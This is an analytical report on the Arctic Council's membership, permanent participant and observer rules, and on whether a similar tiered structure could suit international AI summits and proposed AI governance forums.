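# The Arctic Council's observer and permanent participant roles as a model for AI forums

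## What the Arctic Council is, and who takes part in AI forums today

The Arctic Council is an intergovernmental forum of the eight states with territory north of the Arctic Circle: Canada, Denmark (with Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Its main subjects are environmental protection and sustainable development. Only these eight "Arctic States" make decisions, and they do so by consensus, meaning a proposal passes only if none of them formally objects. Six organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples, called "permanent participants", sit in the same meetings. The Arctic States must consult them fully but do not need their agreement. A larger number of non-Arctic states and organisations attend as observers, without a vote.

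AI forums have no such settled rules about who takes part. Since 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits, each with its own guest list, and people who want the series to last disagree about who should belong. The Council's tiers of participation are one model they could use.

### From Murmansk to Ottawa

Cold War rivalry left the Arctic countries little room to cooperate. *Increasing Relevance of Treaties* (Koivurova, 2014) mentions a 1973 agreement on polar bears among five states as one of the few narrow exceptions. That began to change on 1 October 1987, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, speaking in the northern port of Murmansk, called for the Arctic to become "a zone of peace". The published excerpt of his speech, *Let the North of the globe, the Arctic* (Gorbachev, 1987), contains six proposals. The first two were a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe and limits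 on naval activity in the northern seas. He also proposed joint development of oil, gas and other resources, a conference on coordinating Arctic research (which might set up a joint research council), a common plan for protecting the northern environment, and access for foreign ships to the sea route along the Soviet coast.

Finland took up the environmental part. Officials from the eight countries met in the Finnish town of Rovaniemi in September 1989, and their ministers returned there in June 1991 to sign the *Arctic Environmental Protection Strategy* (1991). The strategy was modest and covered six pollution problems: persistent organic contaminants, oil, heavy metals, noise, radioactivity and acidification. The governments left out global warming and the ozone layer because other forums were already dealing with them. They set up four programmes, on pollution monitoring, the marine environment,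 emergencies, and plants and animals, and all four continue as working groups of the Council.

The Indigenous organisations had no special rank at Rovaniemi. The Strategy's single list of nine observers includes the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, the Nordic Saami Council and an association of Soviet northern peoples alongside West European governments, Poland, two United Nations bodies and a scientific committee. The separate category of permanent participant emerged from the next five years of negotiation, with Canada and the Inuit pushing hardest for it.

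In *Canada and the Origins of the Arctic Council*, Lackenbauer and Dean (2021) trace that bargaining through the documents of the time. Maxwell Cohen, a Canadian legal scholar, had proposed an "Arctic Basin Council" in 1971 without effect. Prime Minister Brian Mulroney revived the idea in a speech in Leningrad in November 1989, and an independent Canadian group, the Arctic Council Panel, then worked out what such a body might look like. The Panel wanted more than observer status for Indigenous organisations, and an open agenda that would have allowed military questions. Some of the people it consulted went further. In 1991 the Labrador Inuit Association proposed "Permanent Members", a status for Arctic Indigenous peoples only, which would have given them a say in the consensus on matters of existential importance to them. Governments did not accept that. A Canadian paper of April 1992 gave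 Indigenous organisations a direct voice as "participants", and by May 1993 the draft declaration used the present term, "permanent participants".

The United States resisted almost throughout. In early 1992 its diplomats tried to persuade the other Arctic governments to decline Canada's invitation to talks, and when that failed it sent embassy officials to observe and register its opposition. American officials did not want military security on the agenda, and they worried that a commitment to "sustainable development" and Indigenous participation could each restrict resource extraction in Alaska. The State Department also objected to the plural in "Indigenous peoples" because it thought the plural implied a right of self-determination. Canada could not go ahead without the Americans because, according to Walter Slipchenko, who coordinated the Panel, Russia and the Scandinavian countries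 were unwilling in 1993 to form a council with Canada alone.

President Bill Clinton agreed to serious talks in February 1995. The talks nearly failed in June 1996, when the Canadian co-chairs threatened to drop the initiative unless the delegates reached agreement by the following day. The delegates did, but in July Rosemarie Kuptana, president of the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, complained that her organisation had lost "an unacceptable amount of ground" since the April draft. She feared that the permanent participants could slip back to being observers. After one more round of talks in August, the eight governments signed the Ottawa Declaration on 19 September 1996.

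The Council's features came from political bargaining rather than first principles, which matters to anyone treating it as a model. The narrow mandate was largely a condition of American membership, and the Indigenous seats were the most that Canada and the Indigenous organisations could secure over American objections. The Council's founding document, the Ottawa Declaration, is also a political declaration rather than a treaty, and Koivurova reports that the United States in particular insisted no treaty was needed.

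### Seats, levels and limits

The Government of Canada's *Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council* (1996) names the eight governments as members and three Indigenous organisations as permanent participants: the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, the Saami Council and the association representing Indigenous minorities of northern Russia. According to the Arctic Institute, a research organisation, the Aleut International Association joined as a permanent participant in 1998, and the Arctic Athabaskan Council and the Gwich'in Council International joined in 2000. Non-Arctic states and intergovernmental, interparliamentary and non-governmental organisations can become observers if the Council judges that they can contribute to its work. By August 2025, 13 states and 25 organisations had observer status, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Arctic Council*.

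The Council works at three levels. Ministers of the Arctic States normally meet every two years and approve the work plans and projects. Between meetings, the Senior Arctic Officials, who are diplomats, steer the Council's activities. Below them, six working groups of experts carry out most of the projects and write the scientific assessments. Four of the groups continue the 1991 programmes. Ministers added one on sustainable development in 1998, and one on reducing contaminants followed in 2006. The upper levels have been much less active since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which led the other members to suspend their participation for a time.

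The chairship rotates among the Arctic States every two years. Canada held it first, from 1996 to 1998. Denmark holds it from 2025 to 2027, and Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, chairs the Council (Ophaug, 2026, *Greenland marks 30 years of Arctic Council cooperation*). Under the Ottawa Declaration, the secretariat and the duty to host meetings were also to rotate. The Council did not get a permanent secretariat until 2013, when one was set up in Tromsø, Norway.

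The Council therefore ran for some 17 years without a permanent central office, which may reassure those who doubt that an AI forum needs one at the start. But it still had continuity in that period, because the working groups carried on from one chairship to the next and the monitoring programme had had its own secretariat, provided by Norway, since 1991. The AI summits have no supporting body of comparable age.

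Two limits on the Council's powers matter for the comparison. The first is in a footnote to the opening article of the *Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council* (Centre for International Law, 1996), which reads "The Arctic Council should not deal with matters related to military security". Lackenbauer and Dean observed in 2021 that most commentators credit this exclusion with keeping the Council going after relations between Russia and the West worsened in 2014. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a much harder test, came after they wrote.

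The Council's authority is also limited. It cannot enforce its recommendations and guidelines, and each Arctic State decides whether to carry them out. It also has no programme budget. The Arctic Institute explains that Arctic States and sometimes other bodies sponsor individual projects, so an idea that has consensus but no sponsor may not go ahead. The Council's decisions are not legally binding, but the eight Arctic States have signed three binding treaties in connection with it, on search and rescue (2011), oil pollution (2013) and scientific cooperation (2017).

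### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Four summits have taken place so far. The numbers in the table count signatories to a text, who are not always the same as the attendees.

| Summit | Host | Endorsements | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
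| Paris, February 2025 | France | About 60 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 88 at the close, 91 in a later count, including international organisations | New Delhi Declaration |

The UK government chose the guests for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that it had convened "leading AI nations", but it cannot have applied that description strictly, since Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines attended as well as the United States and China. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the UK's, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups (among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Tencent) and seven multilateral organisations. These organisations all attended by invitation and had no right to a place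 at this summit or the next.

Only states and the EU endorsed the result, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they acknowledge that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolve to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, cooperating where appropriate. Chile endorsed the declaration without appearing on the guest list, while New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the declaration only in October 2024. These mismatches made no practical difference, though they would raise questions of status in a body with members. The hosts of the next two summits, South Korea and France, were known by the first day, as SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported.

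The AI Seoul Summit produced something close to two tiers of participants, although nobody had set out rules for them. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration of 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement the next day. The smaller group agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that research and test AI systems. The larger group agreed to work on thresholds for "severe" AI risks. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), so at least 28 countries were present on the second day. China was in practice an observer at that session, but it had neither the title nor the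 duties and privileges of an Arctic Council observer.

At the Seoul summit, governments got AI companies to promise that they would present frameworks for managing risk at the next summit, in Paris. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the University of Oxford, counts the companies' voluntary safety commitments among the main achievements of the series. The companies were parties to an outcome in a way that no observer to the Arctic Council is.

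France made its summit much broader. It added tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture, and set up open working groups in the months beforehand. More than 90 countries were due to attend. Roughly 60 signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Counts of the declaration's endorsers differ, partly because more countries signed up after the summit ended. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), from India's public broadcaster, gives 88 countries and international organisations. *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026), published a few days later, gives 89 countries and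 the EU, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia), on an Indian public information site, gives 91. The endorsers include the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

That is a wide coalition, but its members committed to very little. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary and spread over seven "pillars", so the number of endorsements is weak evidence of how many of the same states would join a body that required something of them. Switzerland has announced that it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

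Governments also discuss AI outside the summit series. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers a few weeks in mid-2026 when the UN held a dialogue open to all 193 member states, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led AI organisation. It also describes how France, as host of the June summit of the G7 group of large advanced economies, brought in executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce for talks with the leaders. Company executives now attend more of these meetings, and at higher levels, than they did in 2023, but at the G7 and the AI summits they still need an invitation from the host.

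### A forum whose design is still open

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo shortly before the Paris summit to advise governments on what the summit series should become. They describe a process with no formal structure, in which even the host is chosen ad hoc. They see some benefits in how the series has worked. Heads of government took an interest because each host could shape its own summit, and the regular dates put pressure on companies and ministries to deliver. The drawbacks they list are uncertainty about future summits, uneven quality, and dependence on the host's expertise. Britain and South Korea had expertise in AI safety that later hosts might lack.

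Nearly every basic design question is therefore undecided. The memo lists four options for choosing participants: the host invites whom it likes, countries qualify by fixed criteria, a core group meets with invited guests, or everyone may come. The options for the secretariat range from a small team in the host's own government to an independent office within an international organisation. Velasco and colleagues take their precedents for hosting mostly from the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences. They do not discuss the Arctic Council, and the parallels with it are this report's own.

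The Arctic Council and AI summits differ most in how they make decisions. The Council does not act if any of the eight Arctic States objects. AI summits have no formal vote or veto because they have no members. The host circulates a text, and each country chooses whether to sign it. The Paris statement went ahead without the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. If the summit had followed the Council's rule, with the United States as a core member, the American refusal would have blocked the statement or, more probably, the drafters would have weakened it until the United States could accept it.

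A second difference is how members are determined. In the Arctic, membership depends on geography. Koivurova stresses that the eight states own or have jurisdiction over all the land there and much of the water, and others cannot acquire Arctic territory by investing in it. AI has no comparable criterion. Velasco and colleagues concede that deciding which countries count as "AI-leading" is not straightforward, and a ranking that was fair one year could look arbitrary a few years later.

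An AI forum modelled on the Arctic Council would have a limited group of core member states that make decisions by consensus. Some non-state bodies would hold guaranteed seats with a right to be consulted, and other states and organisations would observe and contribute to technical work. Whether such a forum could work depends on four disputed points.

1. **Whether the structure produced the results.** The Council's admirers point to its scientific assessments and the three treaties. If the arrangement of seats and working groups brought these about, there is a reason to copy it. If the causes lay elsewhere, for instance in melting sea ice or in the money and scientists that a few rich states supplied, an AI forum could adopt the same seating plan and get much less from it.
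2. **Whether seats for non-state bodies carry influence.** Permanent participants can speak but cannot block. It matters how often their views have changed what the Arctic States did. It is also unclear who the equivalent would be on AI. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have the knowledge and the power to carry out what a forum agrees. The Indigenous organisations hold their seats on quite different grounds, as peoples who live with the consequences.
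3. **Whether excluded states accept observer status.** Non-Arctic governments have applied for it, and several more have expressed an interest. But they were asking to watch over a region that belongs to someone else. A government whose citizens use AI every day may see no reason to sit in the second row, particularly when the UN offers it a full seat.
4. **Whether consensus survives conflict between major powers.** The Council brought Russia and the United States together for a quarter of a century, then largely stopped meeting at political level in 2022. An AI forum with the United States and China in its core would start out with a rivalry over the very technology it was meant to discuss.

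## What members, permanent participants and observers may do

The Arctic Council's founding declaration names the three tiers in a few lines, and its Rules of Procedure give the details (Arctic Council, 2013). The Council adopted the rules at its first ministerial meeting, in Iqaluit, Canada, in 1998, and revised them in Kiruna, Sweden, in May 2013. There are 48 rules and two annexes, few enough that the founders of an AI forum could go through them one by one and decide what to keep.

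The 2013 version of the Rules appears to be the current one, since the Arctic Council (2013) lists no later revision in its online archive. All eight Arctic States must agree to any change to the Rules. Two lower-ranking documents give the practical details, and the Senior Arctic Officials can amend both themselves. One is the Observer Manual, a guide for meetings of working groups and other subsidiary bodies. The Arctic Council (2013) records updates to it in October 2015 and October 2016, so details of the 2013 text may have changed. The other is the Arctic Council's *Working Group Common Operating Guidelines* (2016), which has an annex for each of several working groups.

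### Members

A meeting of ministers or Senior Arctic Officials can go ahead with any six of the eight Arctic States present. Two governments cannot prevent a meeting by staying away, but they can still prevent a decision, because Rule 7 requires the consensus of all eight states for every decision. When only six or seven states attend, they can decide among themselves, "subject to confirmation in writing" by each absent state within 45 days of receiving notice. The Rules do not specify what happens if an absent state never replies, but the natural reading is that the decision fails without its confirmation.

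Suppose Iceland and Russia miss a meeting at which the other six members agree on a new programme. If Iceland confirms within a week but Russia does not answer, the programme has not passed, even though seven governments support it.

Decisions are easier to make in working groups and task forces. The Arctic States present decide by consensus, and their decision stands unless an absent state objects in writing within 30 days of receiving the report that contains it.

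The Arctic States also control the Council's agenda. The chairship circulates a draft at least 90 days before a ministerial meeting, accepts proposals for extra items until 60 days before, and sends out a revised draft at least 30 days before. The Arctic States adopt the final agenda by consensus at the opening session, so any one of them can keep a subject off it. The Rules normally bar discussion of anything not on the agenda. The heads of the eight delegations may also meet privately at any time, without permanent participants or observers.

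The Council also controls its working groups' dealings with outside organisations. The Arctic Council's draft *Summary report. SAO plenary meeting* (2015) describes an invitation from the Nordic Council of Ministers, a body for cooperation among the Nordic governments, to the working group that monitors Arctic pollution and climate. The invitation was to an event at that year's Paris climate conference. Several delegates asked the group to decline because they thought it wrong for one working group to appear at another organisation's event when the Council itself would not be there. The officials at the meeting could not agree on who speaks for the Council, though most thought that working-group chairs could speak publicly about technical matters but not policy. Scientists working for an AI forum with these rules could expect similar supervision.

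The Council also cannot expel a member against its will. *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that the Council cannot formally expel Russia without Russia's consent, because all eight members must agree to any decision. The founders of an AI forum could make an exception to this rule for a core member that breaks its commitments. This would be easiest at the start, before any government knows which member the exception might affect.

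### When silence counts as consent

"Tacit approval" means treating silence by a deadline as consent. Consensus already treats silence as consent during a meeting, and the 30-day rule for working groups extends this to governments that are not present.

An absent state's deadline for objecting to a decision depends on which report starts the objection period. The Rules refer only to "a report containing the decision", which could mean the draft or the final report. Under the Arctic Council's working-group guidelines, a group should normally send out a draft report within 14 days of a meeting, allow another 14 days for comments, and submit the final report within 45 days of the meeting. If a meeting ends on 1 March, the draft is due by 15 March and the final report by 15 April. An absent state would have until 14 April to object if the period starts with the draft, and until 15 May if it starts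 with the final report. An AI forum copying the rule would do well to specify which report starts the period.

The working group on Arctic plants and animals has its own version, in which its board may agree to pass a report or an action by "silent approval". Under the same annex, a state or permanent participant that intends to comment but cannot do so by the deadline should notify the group's executive secretary in writing before then, so that its silence is not misread.

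If an absent state does not respond to a decision by ministers, it has withheld its confirmation, whereas not responding to a working group's decision lets it through. This difference makes sense for a body that produces many technical documents and few political ones. A delegation cannot hold up a routine report by not replying, and no minister is committed politically by a decision that nobody in the ministry noticed. However, some of the consent at working level may come from governments that never read the document, most likely those with small delegations and many groups to follow.

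AI summits currently use only the stricter default, under which a government that takes no action on the host's draft statement has not signed it. A summit series that set up standing technical groups could use tacit approval for their reports and require signatures only for declarations.

### Permanent participants

The six Indigenous organisations may take part in all the Council's meetings and activities except private sessions of the Arctic States' heads of delegation. In working groups they sit at the main table with the states. They can propose agenda items for a ministerial meeting on the same timetable as a government. They can raise a point of order, a formal complaint that the meeting is breaking its own rules, and the chair must rule on it at once.

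Permanent participants can propose and lead projects. A discussion paper for observers (Arctic Council, 2016) includes a project on soot and public health led jointly by the Aleut International Association and Sweden. The chair of a working group always comes from an Arctic State, but one of the two vice-chairs of the sustainable development group represents the permanent participants.

Permanent participants do not take part in the decision itself and do not count towards the quorum. The Rules provide for "full consultation" with them at every meeting and in every activity, but neither the Rules nor the founding declaration defines the term. Neither document sets a minimum period for consultation or requires the states to answer an objection. An organisation that thinks the states consulted it too late can only raise a point of order.

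Consulting permanent participants early enough has been difficult. In 2015 the delegates looked for a way to get their views while projects were still taking shape. After "intensive discussion", according to the Arctic Council's draft record, they provisionally adopted a checklist meant to alert permanent participants to new projects so they could work out whether they had the resources to join. The delegates added a question about how a project's organisers had contacted the permanent participants, and a yes/no box in the Council's project-tracking tool to show whether anyone had filled in the checklist. The Ottawa Declaration had promised full consultation 19 years earlier. An AI forum that gives non-state bodies a right to be consulted should probably set the notice period at the same time.

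Under the Ottawa Declaration, an applicant for permanent participant status must be an Arctic organisation of Indigenous peoples with a mostly Arctic Indigenous constituency. It must also represent either one people living in more than one Arctic State, as the Saami Council does, or several peoples living in a single Arctic State, as the Russian association does. An organisation that represents one people in one country therefore does not qualify.

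The Declaration also caps the number of permanent participants below the number of members, so the bodies with a right to consultation can never outnumber the governments that decide. With eight members, the limit is seven, which leaves room for one more organisation. Under the same cap, an AI forum with ten core members would have at most nine permanent participant seats to divide among companies, researchers and civil society groups.

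An applicant needs the support of every Arctic State, and the Rules let any one of them stop the process before any discussion. The chairship circulates the application to the Arctic States and existing permanent participants at least 90 days before a ministerial meeting. If no Arctic State objects by 30 days before the meeting, the application goes on the agenda. If a state objects, the chairship no longer has to list the application. The objecting state does not have to give a reason, and permanent participants have no such power to object.

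### Observers

A non-Arctic state or organisation that wants to observe applies to the chairship, with a memorandum on what it could contribute. Organisations must add an annual report and information on their purpose, activities, governance and number of members. At least 120 days before a ministerial meeting, the chairship sends the list of applicants to the Arctic States and permanent participants. The Arctic States then decide by consensus, taking into account how far each applicant:

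1. accepts and supports the Council's objectives;
2. recognises the Arctic States' sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction in the region;
3. recognises that existing law, notably the law of the sea, already provides a sound basis for managing the Arctic Ocean;
4. respects the culture, values, interests and traditions of Indigenous peoples and other inhabitants;
5. has shown the political will and the money to contribute to the work of permanent participants and other Arctic Indigenous peoples;
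6. has shown Arctic interests and relevant expertise;
7. has shown a concrete interest in supporting the Council's work and the ability to do so, including by helping to bring Arctic concerns to global bodies.

An applicant that satisfies all seven considerations still has no right to admission. The second and third are meant to protect the Arctic States' position as owners of the region and have no obvious counterpart in AI. The fifth would carry over more easily, since an AI forum could expect rich observers to help pay for the participation of poorer bodies that hold consultative seats.

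Observers can lose their status. They should confirm their interest every four years, and the Council requests up-to-date information on their contributions before ministerial meetings. An observer that acts against the founding declaration or the Rules faces suspension. Under Rule 37, observer status lasts only "for such time as consensus exists among Ministers". Read literally, this would let a single Arctic State end an observer's status by withdrawing its agreement, although the Rules set out no procedure for doing so.

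Once admitted, observers are invited to the Council's meetings unless the Senior Arctic Officials decide otherwise. The officials decide by consensus, so all eight governments must agree to exclude observers from any meeting other than a private session of heads of delegation.

Under the Arctic Council's Observer Manual, observers sit near the main table and may speak, if the chair allows it, after the Arctic States and permanent participants. They may submit papers and see all meeting documents except those restricted to Arctic States and permanent participants. They pay their own costs and cannot send another organisation in their place. If an observer delegation ignores these rules, the chair can ask it to leave after consulting the heads of the Arctic State and permanent participant delegations. For ministerial meetings, the Rules mention only written statements from observers.

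If the Arctic States in a working group agree, the chair can also invite any person or organisation with useful expertise to a specific meeting, without giving them lasting status. An AI forum could invite company engineers on the same terms to a session on a particular technical question, without first deciding whether companies should have a tier of their own.

### The three tiers compared

| | Arctic States | Permanent participants | Observers |
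|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Eight | Six, with a limit of seven | 13 states and 25 organisations in August 2025, with no limit in the Rules |
| Admission | Named in the Ottawa Declaration | By consensus of the Arctic States; one objection can keep an application off the agenda | By consensus of the Arctic States, with seven criteria |
| Decisions | Each state can block | Full consultation, no veto | No part |
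| Attendance | All meetings, including private ones | All except private meetings of the states' heads of delegation | By invitation, unless senior officials decide otherwise |
| Working-group seating | Main table | Main table | Near the main table |
| Speaking in working groups | Before observers | Before observers | After the others, at the chair's discretion |
| Points of order | Yes | Yes | No |
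| Ministerial agenda items | May propose | May propose | No right to propose |
| Projects | May propose | May propose | May propose through a state or permanent participant |
| Project funding | No cap | No cap | Combined total no higher than the Arctic States' financing, unless senior officials decide otherwise |
| Loss of status | Not without the state's own consent | No procedure in the Rules | Suspension for breaches; status depends on continuing consensus |

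### An observer's project, step by step

Observers do most of their work in projects. They can propose a project only through an Arctic State or a permanent participant. All observers together may not contribute more money to a project than the Arctic States do, unless the Senior Arctic Officials make an exception.

Suppose an observer state wants to measure soot in the air of Arctic coastal villages, at a cost of 800,000 dollars. It cannot submit the project directly, so it persuades Norway to sponsor it. The two governments write a proposal covering the problem, the reasons for acting, the costs and sources of money, a work plan with dates, and links to the Council's other activities. The working group's template may require more information. For example, the group on plants and animals asks whether traditional and local knowledge would improve the project, and briefly why or why not.

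Norway offers 250,000 dollars towards the budget and Canada offers 150,000, so Arctic States contribute 400,000 in total. All observers combined can give no more than that. The observer that had the idea puts in 300,000 and a second observer puts in 100,000, which brings observer funding to its cap and gives the project the 800,000 it needs.

If a third observer now offered 50,000 dollars, the observers' total would rise to 450,000. The project could accept the money only if Arctic States gave another 50,000, one of the other observers gave less, or the Senior Arctic Officials made an exception. A grant of 50,000 from a permanent participant would not help, because the cap depends only on the Arctic States' contributions. The cap applies to "financial contributions", and it is unclear from the Rules whether these include researchers' time or the use of a ship.

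Proposals should arrive 90 days before the meeting that will consider them, so the deadline for a working-group meeting on 1 October is 3 July. If seven Arctic States attend and agree to a project, the eighth has 30 days after receiving the report to object. If it does not object, the working group's decision stands.

A project that a working group has approved still needs a decision of the Council itself if ministers have not already given a mandate for that kind of work. The Senior Arctic Officials review the proposal and make a recommendation. All eight Arctic governments must then agree, so any of them can block the project, even one that raised no objection in the working group. A project that just misses one ministerial meeting could wait almost two years for the next.

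If the Arctic States contribute nothing to a project, the cap on observers' contributions is also zero. A permanent participant can sponsor an observer's project, but without an exception the observer cannot help pay for it until at least one Arctic State does. This prevents wealthy outsiders from buying a research programme that no member is willing to fund, but it also means that observers' money cannot make up for members' lack of interest. In an AI forum, a similar cap would stop companies from paying for most of the testing of their own models, but the core members would have to provide at least half of the combined funding.

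### How the rules have worked since 2022

The Rules provide for a ministerial meeting every two years and at least two meetings of Senior Arctic Officials a year. Neither kind of meeting now takes place, so the Council relies on other provisions, mainly Rule 14, which allows most decisions to be made in writing. In August 2023 all eight Arctic States agreed on guidelines for written decisions, according to the Belfer Center. A Wilson Center blog post described the step as welcome because the Council could once again publish finished research, close completed projects and start new ones.

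Morten Høglund, the Norwegian diplomat who then chaired the Senior Arctic Officials, told High North News that written procedure was "very cumbersome and demanding". According to the International Arctic Science Committee's *Arctic Council advances resumption of project level work*, working groups had no other way to make decisions until February 2024, when the eight states agreed to let them meet online. The arrangement has been enough to keep a programme going, with 41 projects in the work plans for 2025 to 2027. The Danish chairship has since brought officials, permanent participants and working groups together in consultations that are not formal meetings of the Senior Arctic Officials. Arctic Portal's *Arctic Council tests new consultation model to strengthen cooperation amid ongoing challenges* describes these as a replacement for separate informal talks.

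Observers have lost a good deal in the process, although their rights in the Rules are the same as in 2013. The Belfer Center brief reports that they can take part in online meetings only to a very limited extent, and that cuts to the secretariat's funding have reduced its contact with them. Before 2022 they were active in working-group meetings and talked informally with delegates on the margins. Because observers speak last and have no vote, those conversations may have been worth more to them than the formal right to attend.

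## The case for a small deciding group with lower tiers

Supporters of tiers usually start from a trade-off that affects most international agreements. It is difficult for a forum to admit many states and also ask a lot of each one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, call this the dilemma of breadth and depth. They think a powerful central body for AI would "likely need to restrict membership to have teeth".

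The clearest numbers in the case for a small deciding group come from trade. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26% under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In the round of talks that began in Uruguay in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Group size explains only part of the extra time, because the later talks also covered harder subjects, including services and intellectual property, and created the World Trade Organization.

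Supporters of a small deciding group also cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Broad membership weakened the agreement in this case, but the concession was made for the United States, which a small climate club would also have wanted as a member.

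According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiations on a new technology tend to slow down when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and when some governments or private companies know much more than others. AI meets both conditions. One response is a tiered forum, in which the states with the most at stake settle the terms while the others follow the work and contribute to it. Cihon and colleagues do not propose tiers. They ask whether AI needs one central institution or many scattered ones, and they see promise in splitting off single issues, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons, into treaties that major powers might accept one at a time.

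*International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's 2023 review of proposals for new AI bodies, observes that small clubs such as the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, can often set policy faster because their members already agree on a good deal. A core group containing both the United States and China would get less of this benefit. The review also points to the Human Security Network, which grew from a 1998 declaration by Canada and Norway into a group of 11 states and several non-governmental organisations. It credits the Network with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, among other results, but governments signed that treaty in December 1997, before the declaration.

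### Two tracks for the AI summits

Velasco and colleagues apply the argument for a small core to the AI summit series. They want the summits to focus on "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones available today, because they think the G7, the G20 and the UN all discuss AI but none concentrates on these systems. They expect a smaller group to reach concrete results more easily. They also argue that countries with fewer resources already have a voice on broader AI questions in global institutions, and that the summits should not duplicate those institutions' work.

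They therefore recommend two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would discuss the governance and safety of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and differences between national rules. Track 2 would be open to more countries and would cover AI's public-interest uses and its effects on society. If a summit produces a political declaration, the effort should go into Track 1.

The first two summits had already divided participants in a similar way. At Bletchley Park, a smaller group of leaders met the day after the ministers and agreed an additional statement on safety testing. The same group met again online at the Seoul summit. Under the memo's proposal, membership would be lasting instead of depending on whom the host invites.

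Velasco and colleagues suggest four criteria for Track 1, which the members would review periodically:

- national AI capabilities;
- jurisdiction over the organisations that develop the most advanced AI;
- a concentration of expert talent;
- existing or developing regulation.

They do not say how much weight each criterion should have or where the threshold lies, but they use the criteria to name 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

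Six of the 16 seats would go to the EU and five of its member states, and none to a country in Africa or Latin America. All 16 endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but the other 13 original endorsers, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Israel and Switzerland, would drop to Track 2. That is awkward for a series whose legitimacy Velasco and colleagues want to strengthen. Supporters of universal membership object to any such list. It is also doubtful that AI capability is stable enough to be a test of membership.

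The hosting plan has a related problem. Track 1 countries would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, and hosting would rotate between regions "when feasible". The memo gives Africa, Asia-Pacific and Europe as examples of regions, but none of the 16 is in Africa, so none could bid when Africa's turn came. Switzerland, which is due to host in 2027, would not be eligible either. The rotation could work if the list of members changed, or if a region without a core member could nominate a host from outside the core.

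For continuity, the previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika". A steering committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the Track 1 agenda, and each host would set the Track 2 agenda. Summits would be annual, with a technical meeting of the core group between them.

The secretariat would start with a few permanent staff working alongside a team appointed by the host, and could grow if the membership or workload did. Velasco and colleagues prefer this to a fully independent office because of cost and trust. An office inside the OECD, for example, would belong to an organisation that China has not joined.

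They are less clear about companies. In their summary, they propose adding the leading AI companies to Track 1, with observer status as a fallback if only countries can be members. In the chapter on participation, the companies are observers from the start. The table of final recommendations puts "major AI companies" in Track 1 for "decision-making on advanced AI governance" without mentioning observer status.

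The choice between full membership and observer status would matter because Track 1 members would form the steering committee, which could set the core agenda and propose which countries to invite to Track 2. A company with full membership might have a say in both, while an observer would have none. Two of the memo's 30 authors work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that could gain a seat, and several others work at Chinese institutes. According to a notice in the memo, being an author does not imply agreement with every recommendation. Whether companies should have a guaranteed seat at all is a separate dispute.

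Velasco and colleagues published the memo on 3 February 2025, and it went online again as a preprint in January 2026. It does not name the Arctic Council, and its design only partly resembles the Council's. Track 2 countries would hold their own discussion on other subjects, and the memo gives them no right to attend Track 1, so they would have less access to the governance of advanced AI than a Council observer has to Arctic affairs. The memo also has no equivalent of the permanent participants' right to full consultation. Track 1 members would vote on hosts, but the memo does not specify whether they would make other decisions by consensus or by majority.

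### Proposals to copy the Arctic Council elsewhere

Admirers of the Arctic Council have long thought that other regions could learn from it. Koivurova, Kankaanpää and Stepien, who worked at the University of Lapland in Finland, make the most careful case for this in *Innovative Environmental Protection* (2015). Legal scholars had usually looked for lessons the Arctic could take from elsewhere, such as the Antarctic treaties or agreements on regional seas. The three researchers asked what the Arctic could offer other regions.

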